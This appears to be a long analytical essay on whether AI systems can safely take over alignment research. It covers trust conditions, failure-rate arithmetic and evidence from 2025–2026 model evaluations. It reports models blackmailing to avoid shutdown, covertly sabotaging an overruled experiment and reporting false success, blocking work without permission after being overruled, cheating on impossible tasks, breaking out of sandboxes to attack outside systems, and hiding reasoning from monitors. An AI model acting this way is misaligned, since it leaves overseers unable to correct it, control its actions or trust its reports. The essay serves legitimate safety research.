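A supervised alignment MVP has to meet a higher standard. As Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, having an MVP doesn't imply a hand-off, because even an expert-level system may still need people to keep its research sound and safe. He thinks this could in principle be true even of systems much better at alignment research than any human. Supervision needn't delay the research, which could continue without waiting for approval while people read it as it appeared and stepped in only when they found a problem.

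In this arrangement, the system and its supervisors have to be reliable together, even if the system isn't reliable by itself. Its failures must leave traces that people can recognise, and people must find the failures before the consequences become permanent. As Carlsmith says, how much people should be involved depends on trade-offs, because more supervision may cause a developer to lose its lead.

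After a hand-off, people no longer provide that second chance. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "full deference". Developers trust the AI with everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Redwood Research stresses that deference comes in degrees. Developers might trust an AI to run experiments but still make the strategic decisions themselves until they have an AI whose strategic judgement they also trust. The required reliability can therefore rise one task at a time, and a patched system may be reliable enough for one task but not for another.

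### Clymer's two conditions

Developers need some argument for trusting the system before they hand alignment research over to it. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes a naive plan in which developers build an AI that can replace a top researcher and then ask it to "solve alignment". If they have no prior reason to think the AI shares their goals, they may irreversibly give power to a system that doesn't.

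Clymer uses *deferred task* to mean the part of the remaining safety work that developers entrust to the AI. The task might be to build a safe superintelligence outright, to build a more capable successor that carries on the work, or only to advise developers on whether to trust the AI itself with one of those jobs. He argues that handing over the task is safer than keeping people in charge of it if two conditions hold.

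The *capability condition* is that the agents are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the deferred task. That includes machine-learning research and engineering, conceptual ability, anticipating threats, foreseeing the effects of their own actions and watching for their own mistakes. Clymer would check this roughly as an employer checks a candidate. Researchers would interview the agents at length, work with them for several months and try hard to make them fail. The agents should prove more competent, reliable and wise than the human staff.

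Employers also look at a candidate's record, and a newly trained model has none. As a substitute, Clymer suggests removing a period of research from the training data, such as all AI safety research from 2024, and asking the agents to make progress on the same problems. If they rediscovered many of the results much faster than people first found them, developers would have some evidence that the agents can do good research over long periods.

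Such tests would be expensive, and Clymer expects developers to run only a few. Keeping the answers out of the training data would also be hard, because later papers repeat earlier findings. If filtering is too hard, Redwood Research suggests training a model only on data from well before the period being tested. It also suggests using unpublished research, such as work held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Even a perfect test would cover only discoveries people have already made, so a system could pass it and still lack the insight that Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment requires. But a system could meet Clymer's condition without that insight, because the people the agents replace may lack it too.

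The *trust condition* is that the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace. Clymer calls an agent trustworthy if it behaves in tests as it will in use, in every respect that matters for safety. So the agents must look at least as safe as the staff, be about as safe as they look, and stay that way until the deferred task is finished. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than capability. Developers can establish capability by watching what the agents do, but watching is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because an agent that is faking good behaviour will also look good. His grounds for trust are that the agents are aligned, that they can't get around the controls on them, that more human-supervised research would add little, or that the agents have incentives to behave.

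The length of the task makes the condition much more demanding. By Redwood Research's rough estimate, the AIs might run as thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies at perhaps fifty times human speed for months, which amounts to a decade or two of human time. They would have to stay aligned throughout, as they learned more about their situation and reflected on it. Redwood Research proposes a trial project a fifth as long as the real one, so that developers would only need to extrapolate to a project five times longer. But the trial would have to leave out the most dangerous steps, such as training a more powerful AI, so developers would learn least about the steps that matter most. Redwood Research guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting a month of safe, expert-level work from the AIs, rather than in extending that to a decade.

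### What the bar leaves out and what it adds

Neither condition requires the patches to work on a superintelligence. Redwood Research recommends that developers hand over to systems that think no better than top human experts, since these would be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They would still work faster than people, perhaps more than thirty times faster. Their job would include aligning any smarter systems.

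The conditions don't require an AI to have complete human values either. Clymer says that human researchers are a mixture of people earnestly trying to do their jobs and others seeking approval from their peers, so an AI needn't be a moral paragon to match them. Redwood Research compares the alignment it wants with that of a group of "relatively virtuous safety researchers". The systems would accept correction and shutdown and would not seize power, and people would decide the long-run future. This avoids much of the difficulty Arbital described, that nobody can write down what humans value. Some value judgements can't wait, though. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI lobbying a government while a rival company's AI, which the lobbying AI believes is scheming, uses extreme powers of persuasion. The lobbying AI needs some view of how far it may go.

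In other respects, a patched system would have to be more reliable than an ordinary product. Most chatbot tests look for answers that would harm or mislead a user, and users often notice such faults. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in 2026, instead assesses eight pathways by which the model might contribute to a catastrophe. These include deliberately doing slightly worse work across many safety projects, sabotaging particular ones, hiding openings in code for later misaligned models to use, poisoning the data that trains those models, and copying itself to outside computers and operating independently. Users might see nothing wrong in any of these cases.

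Withheld effort is probably the hardest of these to detect. Clymer distinguishes sabotage by falsehood, such as misreporting an experiment, from sabotage by omission, such as neglecting a promising approach that people would have pursued. People can rerun a suspicious experiment, but they can't check an idea that the system never mentioned. Ordinary checks are also less useful against deliberate sabotage. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that a manager whose checks catch accidental bugs in an employee's code may still miss bugs that the employee is trying to hide.

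Honest reporting of failures also matters more in research than in most products. A customer will soon discover that a program doesn't run, but a developer who is wrongly told that a search for hidden faults found nothing may never find out, and may release the next model because of the report. Current models don't always report failures honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by OpenAI that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of attempts.

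Finally, the fixes have to survive further training. Developers are likely to keep training a research system to make it better at research, and each round could undo an earlier patch or introduce a new fault. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, but it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A fault that returns in a chatbot is a nuisance that somebody can fix again, but after a hand-off there may be nobody in a position to notice it.

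### An illustration with numbers

The arithmetic below is an illustration, with invented failure rates. Take Clymer's 10,000 four-hour tasks a day and let the work run for 180 days, roughly the six months that he elsewhere supposes AI agents might have to make superintelligence safe. That makes $N = 1.8$ million tasks. Call an action a "grave act" if it could lead to a catastrophe, such as poisoning a successor's training data. Suppose that each task carries the same small chance $p$ of a grave act, and that one task's outcome has no bearing on another's. The chance of at least one grave act in the whole run is

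$$P = 1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general form of this formula, in which the chance can differ between requests. They examine why a model can pass a small test and then fail in use, which happens partly because it then handles many more requests.

If $p$ is one in a million, the expected number of grave acts is $Np = 1.8$, and the chance of at least one is about 83%. If $p$ is one in a hundred million, the chance falls to about 1.8%. To keep it below 1%, $p$ would have to be no more than about one in 180 million.

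These figures treat every grave act as a disaster, which is too pessimistic if someone can stop or reverse some of these acts. Let $c$ be the share of grave acts that people or monitoring systems stop before harm occurs, and $r$ the share of the remaining acts that people can reverse. The exponent then becomes $Np(1-c)(1-r)$.

| Chance of a grave act per task | Stopped in time | Reversible, of the rest | Chance of at least one lasting harm |
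|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | none | none | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | none | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | none | none | 1.8% |

So catching nine in ten grave acts, and undoing nine in ten of those that get through, lowers the risk as much as making the system a hundred times more reliable. A supervised MVP can therefore be far less reliable than a system after hand-off and still be as safe to use. Developers could also reduce the number of tasks that give the system an opportunity for a grave act. If only one task in a thousand did, 1,800 tasks would matter instead of 1.8 million, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a grave act on each would be low enough to bring the total risk to 1.8%.

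Catching a grave act also warns developers that something is wrong. Suppose they halt the work the first time they catch one. If the rate is one in a million and they catch nine in ten, the chance of lasting harm falls from 16% to about 8%, even if no act is reversible. Lasting harm now occurs only if they miss the first grave act. But there is an 80% chance that they will have to halt before the six months are over. They would then need a new patch, another system or more time, and anyone counting on the finished research would have to do without it.

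The calculation assumes that $c$ is the same for every grave act, which favors the developers. A scheming system would wait for the moments when people were least likely to notice, so the share of acts that developers catch in ordinary tests would be a poor guide to the share they would catch at those moments.

The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training sets inside it, so a fault in one copy is usually a fault in all of them. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the system has a hidden fault, and that a faulty system commits a grave act on one task in a thousand. The average rate is still one in a million per task, but the chance of at least one grave act is now only 0.1%. If the fault exists, however, there would be about 1,800 grave acts, or ten a day. A monitor that caught 99 in every 100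 would still miss about 18 of them. Developers therefore learn very little from an average failure rate alone, since the same average can mean an 83% chance of an isolated incident or a 0.1% chance of something like a revolt.

Correlation does more damage when copies of the system check each other's work. Suppose one copy commits a grave act on one task in 10,000, and a second copy reviews every task and overlooks one grave act in 10,000. If the two failures were independent, a grave act would get through on one task in a hundred million, and the chance of at least one would again be 1.8%. But if whatever misled the first copy often misleads the second too, so that it overlooks one grave act in a hundred, the rate rises to one task in a million and the chance of at least one is back at 83%. If the reviewer always made the same mistake as the first copy, about 180 grave acts would get through.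 The system's safety therefore depends on how often the reviewer fails when the first copy has failed, which testing each copy separately won't reveal.

### Are human researchers the right comparison?

Clymer compares the agents with human staff because he thinks it would be very hard to estimate the absolute risk of a hand-off. Developers can choose between handing over the work and keeping people in charge without that estimate, because they only need to know which is safer. He also warns against assuming that human oversight is safe, since people can leak secrets, poison training data, collude with a misaligned AI or make mistakes. To simplify the comparison, he imagines the same organisation in both cases, with AI agents replacing the people.

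This is a sensible way to frame the decision, but people and AI agents differ in ways that make it harder to tell when an agent is as safe as a person.

The most obvious difference between the agents and human researchers is speed. A hundred researchers who each did two four-hour tasks every working day would do about 25,000 tasks in six months. If each task carried a one-in-a-million chance of a grave act, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 2.5%. Agents that were equally trustworthy on each task would have an 83% chance, because they would do 72 times as much work in the same six months. The researchers would run the same risk if they did all 1.8 million tasks, but that would take them 36 years, during which they, their successors, courts, journalists and governments would have a chance to notice that something was going wrong. For the comparison to be fair, the agents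 have to match human staff over the whole deferred task, as Clymer's condition says, and not just on a typical task.

People's failures are also less correlated than those of AI agents. Clymer worries that a single persuasive idea, perhaps a piece of philosophy, could spread through a population of identical agents and change what they value, where human overseers might have noticed and stepped in. He therefore wants the agents' failures to be no more correlated with each other than they are with human failures, which is a strict requirement for copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents share weights, training data and training processes, which makes their work more correlated than human research. They don't claim that human researchers are independent, since people in one field share biases too.

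Human staff are also much better understood. According to Redwood Research, trial periods work fairly well for people partly because employers know how people's abilities and habits tend to vary, and they know far less about how those of AI systems vary. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that a researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good work, and that this evidence is harder to get for an AI. The AI's honest mistakes may also be strange. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, where the model under test can read it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

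Clymer agrees that developers should demand more evidence about AI than about people. His standard requires only that the agents behave as safely as people during the deferred task, and it does not specify how much testing is needed to show this.

A comparative standard also has the weakness that it gets easier to meet as human oversight gets worse, however well anyone understands the agents. Once people are rubber-stamping 10,000 tasks a day, they provide little safety, so an AI has to be only slightly better to pass. Redwood Research acknowledges something close to this when it describes the point at which deferring to AI looks no worse than the alternatives, and warns that this point might be extremely risky if developers are running out of time. Passing would mean only that a hand-off was the better of two options, both of which could be terrible. Clymer compares a hand-off only with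 continued human oversight, so whether to slow down instead is a separate question.

### How much testing would be enough?

Testing can't easily show whether a system is reliable enough. A system with a true failure rate of $p$ has about an $e^{-np}$ chance of passing $n$ independent tests without failing. That chance drops to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million tests without a single grave act. For a rate below one in a hundred million, they would need about 300 million tests, which would take 82 years at 10,000 tests a day.

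Testers can learn more from a small set of requests by estimating how likely each one is to produce a bad answer, since a request that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a bad one. Jones and colleagues estimated these chances by putting each request to a model many times or by calculating them directly. They found that the riskiest requests in a sample followed a regular pattern, which they could extend to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

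A factor of ten is the difference between a 1.8% chance of a grave act and a 16% chance. The method also assumes that the requests in the test are the same kind as those in use, but a research system would work on problems that nobody had tested it on. Nor does the method work for a system that recognises a test and behaves better because of it.

The same arithmetic applies to any single patch. Suppose developers patch a fault and then see no sign of it in 10,000 trials. This shows with 95% confidence only that the fault now occurs in fewer than about three tasks in 10,000. Over 1.8 million tasks, a rate just below that limit would cause about 540 failures. To claim more, developers need a reason to think the patch removed the cause of the fault, or some way to catch the failures that remain.

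## Do patches hold on today's most capable systems?

A fault can disappear from a developer's tests because the patch removed its cause, because the fault now appears only in similar situations that the tests don't cover, or because the model has learned to recognise the tests. The scores look the same in all three cases, so a lower failure rate is weak evidence that the patch worked until someone checks how the model behaves in situations its developers neither trained nor tested it on.

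### The blackmail patch

The best-documented patch on a leading model concerns blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail engineers who were about to shut it down. Anthropic calls such behaviour *agentic misalignment*, meaning harmful action by a model working on its own with tools. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, some earlier models chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials (the figure for Claude Opus 4), but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

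In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account of this work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the fault mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools by itself. In an agentic scenario, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in stories often do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

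Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious patch, which was to train the model on scenarios like the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When they used transcripts in which the model also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

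That patch worked on the test, but training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, in which one AI tries to get another to misbehave across many situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such patches risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Something similar happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two models that Anthropic trained on these imitation tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, and in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" with this model. That holds for the test, but in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months later.

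A different patch worked more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. The AI itself is never tempted, so the training looks quite unlike the test. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation tests, and the resulting model also did better in the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

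In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The gains from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. This is some evidence for Armstrong's hope that a system could learn what its patches have in common, provided the patches teach reasons as well as answers. However, Anthropic conducted the wider audit itself, and an AI grading another AI could share its blind spots.

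### Other faults in the same setting

Once blackmail had become rare, Anthropic and outside researchers looked for other failures by testing models from six companies in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

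One scenario closely resembles the work an automated alignment researcher would do. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent for a fictional alignment project. The team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and Gemini objected. After the team overruled it, Gemini changed the experiment so that it did nothing, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions about what had gone into the run.

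Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the remaining ten models made none in 200 runs. Open interference was more widespread. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, but both told the team. A research manager could tolerate this more easily than covert sabotage, though it would still slow the research.

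Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers. They developed the scenario by testing it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model might fail in a version nobody tried.

Nothing suggests that these faults are the next-best option after blackmail, which is what the theory of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict. Gemini never received Anthropic's patch, and none of the Claude models that Lynch and colleagues tested in this scenario covertly sabotaged the work. The findings seem to fit Vaniver's comparison with computer security better, in which fixing one hole doesn't tell you how many others there are.

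### Cheating on tasks that nobody can do

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, such as altering the tests so that broken code passes. Developers measure it with impossible coding tasks, where any apparent success is a cheat because no honest solution exists.

Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time by default, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Bowkis and colleagues. They also cite a 29% rate of false claims to have finished for GPT-5.5. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the safety report that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives the same 45% for the older Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Mythos Preview. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and to 20% for Mythos Preview. The instruction helped the newer model more, but 20% is still a high rate for a model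 that has been told not to cheat.

Later models from OpenAI are more honest about their work, but they still sometimes misrepresent it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report for its newest released model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to mislead, Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as Sol. When a task needed a search tool that was broken, Astra failed to mention the problem about a tenth as often as Sol did.

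In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on tasks in its real training environments also became misaligned in other ways. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made them behave well in conversation but not in agentic work, the same gap that Kutasov and colleagues found behind the blackmail. More varied safety training helped to close the gap, as did *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to break rules.

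Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied the same problem on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside companies to get the answers. It tampered with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons because a grader seemed likely to reward it. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

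Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. One of them remarked that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that the model was misaligned at all. The misalignment is hard to detect even though the model has no plan to hide it, because the model cheats only when there is a score to gain. Real models should be less extreme, because Qi and colleagues deliberately kept hackable environments that Anthropic works to find and remove. But an automated researcher would encounter scores throughout its work, because its developers would choose research problems on which they can measure progress.

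### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during three evaluations, and in August it found a fourth case. All four Anthropic cases took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

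In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as a mixture of recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

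Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its pre-release tests found nothing this severe. Those tests had never included the kind of exercise that exposed the problem, one with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the problem. In one, the model had to find a hidden piece of information that it could get only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, the model could not finish ordinary technical work without breaking out of its restricted environment. The table gives the results, roughly from older to newer models.

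| Claude model | Did something severely harmful to reach the hidden information | Tried to break out of its environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic seems to be getting rid of the fault in the right-hand column, but not the one in the middle column, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are much safer than Mythos 5 but no safer than Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 found "no new concerning alignment properties." That may be correct, since the faults were old, but it shows that a developer can learn little from the absence of *new* faults.

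These percentages probably overstate the danger, because the AI that ran the tests was trying to provoke the models. In every severely harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions come up in real use.

More encouragingly, biased reasoning has become less common in Anthropic's recent models, although nobody was tracking it closely or training specifically against it before the incidents. Anthropic thinks better training environments are responsible. If so, a general improvement partly fixed the fault, as a developer would hope from a patch that reaches the cause.

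OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra look better still:

| What the model did, in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside the scope of a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
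| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The planted-target test came out of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI did not create training environments to match it. Training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the test measures whether that lesson carried over. OpenAI built the tests with warnings and with the automated reviewer only after it had finished training Astra. All this makes Astra's zeros better evidence than Sonnet 4.5's. (On the planted-target test, 55.4% is Sol's rate at maximum reasoning effort. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what seems to be the same test.)

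The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested Astra in a similar situation, giving it hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the institute said more clearly that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise permitted, and often went ahead anyway.

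A single clear sentence removed nearly all of the problem, but somebody had to think of it. Later results from the institute were worse. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate of completed attacks at 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, compared with 6.3% for Sol. On this measure the newer model is less safe, although it did better on all five of OpenAI's tests in the table.

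In September 2026, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had just reported reducing this kind of fault, but it was a problem again one version later. The testing did work, since OpenAI found the fault before release.

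### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

If a model can tell when it is being tested, its good results may be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from acting covertly. The models acted covertly less often after the training, but they often recognised that they were being tested, which might explain part of the improvement.

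A year later Apollo tested Astra and had the same difficulty. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, and in none of 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm false labels would do. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned in about half of all samples that it might be in a test. At the setting below, the figure was 41%, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

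Some evidence suggests that recognising tests explains only a small part of the general improvement. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that was making the model much more likely to notice tests. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the final model noticed tests much less often and was also much less misaligned. If noticing tests had been suppressing bad behaviour, we would expect the final model to be more misaligned.

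OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on real work instead of invented scenarios. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, kept each conversation as it was, and had both models write the next turn, with an AI simulating the tools. An automated monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Astra's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on the suspicions it wrote down, though this comparison would miss any it didn't write down.

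A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual, and there is no simple way to correct its test score for this. In Anthropic's simulations, models did serious harm only when they had written that something about the situation was fake.

The model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to underperform on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI does not know why Astra has more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not train the model directly on what its reasoning looked like, but the control grew during reinforcement learning. Most of these findings come from tests that asked the model to evade monitoring,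 and OpenAI regards Astra as better aligned overall. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that some of the "better aligned" behaviour may be a warning sign.

This complicates the comparison on real coding tasks, because OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment by reading the chain of thought. A model could get fewer flags by misbehaving less or by writing less about its misbehavior. Astra's better results in tests that graded its actions make it more likely that it misbehaves less, but they can't show how much of the drop in flags comes from better behavior.

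Anthropic has seen a model's reasoning mislead a monitor even when the model wasn't trying to hide anything. The monitor, designed mainly to catch sabotage, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### Leike's optimism and Hubinger's doubts

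Leike and Hubinger largely agree about the facts. They disagree about how much the success so far tells us about the problems to come.

In January 2026, Leike concluded that developers can keep misalignment under control while they scale up reinforcement learning. Before developers began to use much more of it, many alignment researchers had expected it to turn language models into agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people to protect those goals. Early results looked that way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to tamper with test cases, OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive, and most models of the time would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Leike was worried enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, scored much better in Anthropic's automated audits than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November.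 Models from OpenAI and Google improved at about the same time.

Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more hopeful, cutting his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Hubinger, writing two months before Leike, thought that nobody had yet met the hard part. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher, that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. But he argues that the record so far would look much the same if the real difficulty were closer to that of the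 Apollo programme.

In early 2024 he had described three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model and estimated the probability that each would become a catastrophic problem.

- Training on text alone might do it, which he put at 5–10%. Models have grown a great deal since then without this happening, and he lowered the figure to 1–5%.
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had picked up from its training text, at 10–15%. This has happened, but in an easy form. The characters so far resemble the villains of science fiction, announce their intentions in their reasoning and give themselves away in invented scenarios. A more capable model could instead act out its best guess at how a real misaligned superintelligence would behave, which would include hiding it.
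- Long-horizon training might produce an agent with goals of its own, at 20–25%. A model that learns to run a business for months gets rewarded for gathering resources and influence. If it comes to have long-term goals, it has a reason to fake good behaviour so that training leaves those goals alone. After that, training has nothing to correct. He thought developers had hardly begun this kind of training.

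The events of 2026 partly support both Hubinger and Leike. The known faults are no longer as easy to detect as Hubinger described. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how reckless Mythos 5 was, and in a study that Hubinger co-wrote, ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed Hacker-Opus's faults. Yet neither model looks like the agent he fears most. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents it examined, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus cared about reward beyond the task it was working on. The misbehaviour consists of reckless and dishonest ways of finishing a task, and developers have reduced some of it from one release to the next, as Leike expects.

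### From these models to an automated researcher

The more closely a system that does alignment research resembles today's models, the more of this carries over to it. Carlsmith expects the first such systems to resemble them closely. If he is right, current tests are directly relevant. Some of these tests already involve safety research. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging such research in a simulated AI company, and Astra rarely refused to help. Gemini's behaviour in the scenario from Lynch and colleagues shows that not every leading model behaves this well.

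In these results, patched models were most likely to fail on scored tasks that were very hard or impossible and had unclear limits on what was allowed. Alignment research has many such tasks, because researchers often can't know in advance whether a question has an answer. A model's failure rate in ordinary coding therefore probably underestimates its failure rate in research. However, the worst incidents happened when models had been told to attack computers and their usual safeguards were switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In the company's tests, its new monitors for break-out attempts, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

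Present tests can't establish the very low failure rates that unsupervised research would need. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs are an unusually large sample, but by the previous section's reasoning about clean tests, they show only that the rate of false labels is probably below about one in 6,700 for that scenario and those instructions. In OpenAI's comparison on real coding tasks, Astra had a serious flag about once every 1,600 tasks. The examples OpenAI published, such as using a service's secret key or changing a deployment safeguard without permission, look far less serious than the "grave acts" in the earlier calculation. But at Clymer's 10,000 tasks a day, there would be about six flags a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

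If the research systems instead come from the long-horizon training that Hubinger describes, today's results are much weaker evidence about them, because developers would be patching a kind of fault they have little experience with.

People need time to find even familiar faults. The fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed took place in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. In Clymer's scenario, AI agents might have about six months to make superintelligence safe.

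## How much alignment research can AI systems do today?

Patches only need to hold until AI systems can take over alignment research, so the plan to rely on them depends on how much of that research AI can already do. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving AI agents real research problems. The agents did very well when a computer could score each attempt, and badly when they had to decide what counted as a good answer.

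### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

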